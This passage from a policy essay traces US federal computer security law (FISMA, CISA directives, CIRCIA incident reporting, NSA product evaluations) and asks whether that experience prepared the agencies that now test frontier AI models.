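The commissioner's office began by overseeing the state and later oversaw companies. It was suited to the later role partly because it was already independent, as it had needed to be to criticize the government. Forty years of handling data protection cases must also have helped. The United States could not have done the same, because Congress had reduced its privacy commission to a temporary study group.

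### Securing the government's computers

The Computer Security Act of 1987 required federal agencies to identify computers holding sensitive information, write security plans for them and train staff. It made the National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, responsible for security standards for civilian systems and left classified and military systems to the NSA. Congress wanted this division partly because a 1984 presidential directive had given the NSA a broader role, and critics feared that an intelligence agency would gain influence over civilian and private databases.

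In 2002 the Federal Information Security Management Act (FISMA) required every agency to run a security program, have it independently evaluated each year, and report incidents to a federal center. NIST wrote the standards, including the long catalog of safeguards that Pahlka thinks agencies apply too rigidly.

NIST's work for agencies later helped it advise companies. In 2014 it published a voluntary Cybersecurity Framework for companies running critical infrastructure, such as power grids. The framework cited the federal catalog as well as industry standards. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is also organized around a few broad functions. This is one of the clearest links between rules on the government's own computers and later work on AI, but it concerns only general risk management.

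A 2014 update to FISMA let the Department of Homeland Security issue binding operational directives, which order civilian agencies to deal with particular security problems. CISA took over this work when Congress created it in 2018. In November 2021 it used a directive to set up a public list of software flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. Agencies had to fix each flaw by a deadline, typically two weeks for recent ones.

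CISA's list does not bind private companies, but many use it to decide what to fix first. It is useful to them because a bank and a government department often run the same software, with the same flaws. An agency's explanation of how it calculates housing benefits would be much less useful to a bank. Maintaining the list also gives CISA's staff practice in judging evidence of attacks and deciding which problems are urgent, which would help them assess incident reports from frontier developers.

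CISA has had less success in getting agencies to obey. More than 75 percent of civilian agencies missed the deadline in a directive on cloud security, according to *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders* (Starks, 2026). The department's inspector general found that CISA lacked the power to compel agencies to comply, even though its directives are called binding. Writing directives can teach CISA a lot about security, but it teaches little about enforcement when agencies ignore them.

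Agencies also still struggle to list their equipment. OMB told them to complete inventories of networked devices, such as building controls and hospital equipment, by September 2024. Two years later, only seven of 22 agencies had fully met OMB's requirements, according to GAO's *Internet of Things* (2026). Inventories remain difficult after decades of computer security rules, which suggests that the problems with AI inventories may not disappear with practice.

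### From agencies' incident reports to companies'

In March 2022 Congress extended incident reporting to private companies through the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). Covered organizations will have to tell CISA about a serious cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it happened, and about a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it.

More than four years later, these duties were still not in force. CISA proposed a detailed rule in April 2024 but missed its October 2025 deadline to finish it. It invited more comments in February 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026) reports that the final rule went to the White House for review on October 1 and was still there on November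 10. Until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. Many comments on the proposed rule asked for a narrower scope and a lighter burden.

Agencies had been reporting incidents under FISMA for almost two decades when Congress passed CIRCIA. That experience made CISA a natural choice to receive companies' reports, but it does not explain why Congress acted. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) attributes the law to concerns after major attacks, including the SolarWinds hack and the attack on Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to much of the East Coast.

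In the SolarWinds case, hackers got into several federal agencies through software that the agencies had bought, and a private security company, FireEye, discovered the operation. The breach of the government's own computers did help produce a law for companies, but it did so because the government's defenses had failed, rather than because officials had become good at security and then extended their methods.

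CISA may still carry some methods over from agencies to companies. In November 2026 it introduced a more detailed reporting form, which covers topics including malware and insider threats and uses a standard vocabulary for attackers' behavior. Agencies must report, and companies can do so voluntarily. CISA has not announced whether it will use the form under CIRCIA. If it does, companies will fill in a form that CISA first tried on agencies and volunteers.

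### How the NSA learned to test commercial products

The NSA has protected the government's secret communications since its founding in 1952, while also trying to read other countries'. As the military began to rely on computers made by private companies, the NSA had to judge whether those computers were safe enough for classified work.

The Defense Department set up a computer security center at the NSA in 1981. Two years later the center published the Orange Book, known by the color of its cover, which set criteria for rating how well a system could protect classified information. A company that wanted to sell to the military could submit its product, and NSA evaluators then examined the design, tested the product and rated it.

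The NSA's evaluations of private companies' technology are the closest precedent in either field for the voluntary testing of frontier models. The companies cooperated, and the NSA examined their technology against standards that the government had written. Evaluations could take years, and by the time one was finished the company might be selling a newer version, a problem that model testers would recognize. Executive Order 14409 allows up to 30 days for frontier models.

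A 1990 presidential directive put the NSA's director in charge of securing national security systems across the government. This gave the agency a continuing reason to study weaknesses in commercial technology. In January 2020, for instance, it told Microsoft about a serious flaw in Windows that could have let attackers pass off malicious software as legitimate.

### Did computer security rules prepare the bodies now testing AI?

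The bodies that the order put in charge of testing frontier models may have gained part of their competence from rules on the government's own computers, but apparently not from rules on its own AI. The NSA is exempt from the AI inventory, and CISA's directives and incident reports grew out of computer security law.

The case is strongest for CISA. FISMA gave it power over civilian agencies, a steady supply of incident reports and a reason to track dangerous flaws. But CISA also grew out of programs that helped private companies protect infrastructure, so it would have had some of its expertise without FISMA. The Treasury, the third body in charge, probably learned more from working with banks on their security than from protecting its own computers.

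The NSA's case has a strong rival explanation. The agency employs people to break into foreign computers, and the order's benchmarks measure how well a model can carry out cyber operations. Breaking into well-defended networks is better preparation for designing such a test than writing security requirements for American agencies.

The NSA's offensive work has produced the necessary skills. In 2017 attackers used EternalBlue, a stolen NSA tool that exploited a flaw in Windows, to spread the WannaCry ransomware around the world, disrupting British hospitals. The NSA had built the tool to gather intelligence, not to comply with a rule about the government's own systems.

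If the government had never regulated its own computers, the NSA would still have had its hackers, and the White House would probably still have chosen it to assess cyber capabilities. But the NSA might have been worse at some of the work, such as examining a company's product with the company's cooperation and explaining the weaknesses it found. Protecting secret systems also gave the agency practice in keeping developers' information confidential.

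Nobody outside the NSA can measure how much each kind of work contributed, because staff careers and budgets are largely secret. The distinction is also less clear in practice than on paper, since defenders need to know how attackers work. In 2016 the agency began merging its offensive and defensive divisions so that they could share expertise.

Past experience also helps only if experienced people stay. In August 2026, five House Democrats asked GAO to study workforce cuts at CISA, complaining that Congress knew too little about them (Geller, 2026, *House Democrats ask GAO to study CISA workforce cuts*). CISA could have the right precedents but lack the staff to use them. Although the order does not mention CAISI, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expects it to play a meaningful part in the reviews because so much of the government's technical expertise is there.

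### Why computer security went further than privacy

| | US privacy | US computer security |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent specialist body | None; Congress gave oversight to OMB | NIST, the NSA and later CISA |
| Overlap between government and companies | Partial: similar records, but different powers and legal limits | Large: often the same software and the same attackers |
| How failures came to light | Complaints, lawsuits and investigations | The same, plus attacks that could shut systems down |
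| Main benefit to companies or their regulators | Principles, and evidence on what not to copy | Standards, warnings about flaws and tested reporting methods |
| Binding duties on companies | Separate laws for different industries | Also mostly by industry; CIRCIA's wider reporting duty was still pending in November 2026 |

The government needs a permanent body to retain what it learns. The privacy commission wrote a thoughtful report and then closed, while NIST and the NSA could keep revising their methods for decades. Hesse's commissioner shows that a privacy office could do the same, so the more technical nature of computer security does not fully explain the difference.

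The overlap in technology was probably just as important. Agencies could share a warning about a software flaw with companies almost unchanged, whereas much of the Privacy Act concerned the government's special power over its citizens. Internal-use rules for AI resemble both cases. Their provisions on fair decisions and appeals are closer to the Privacy Act, and OMB oversees both. But agencies increasingly use the same frontier models as everyone else, so a flaw that one agency finds could matter to all of the model's users. CISA's list of exploited flaws would be a better template for sharing that knowledge than the AI inventory, which does not record which model an agency is using.
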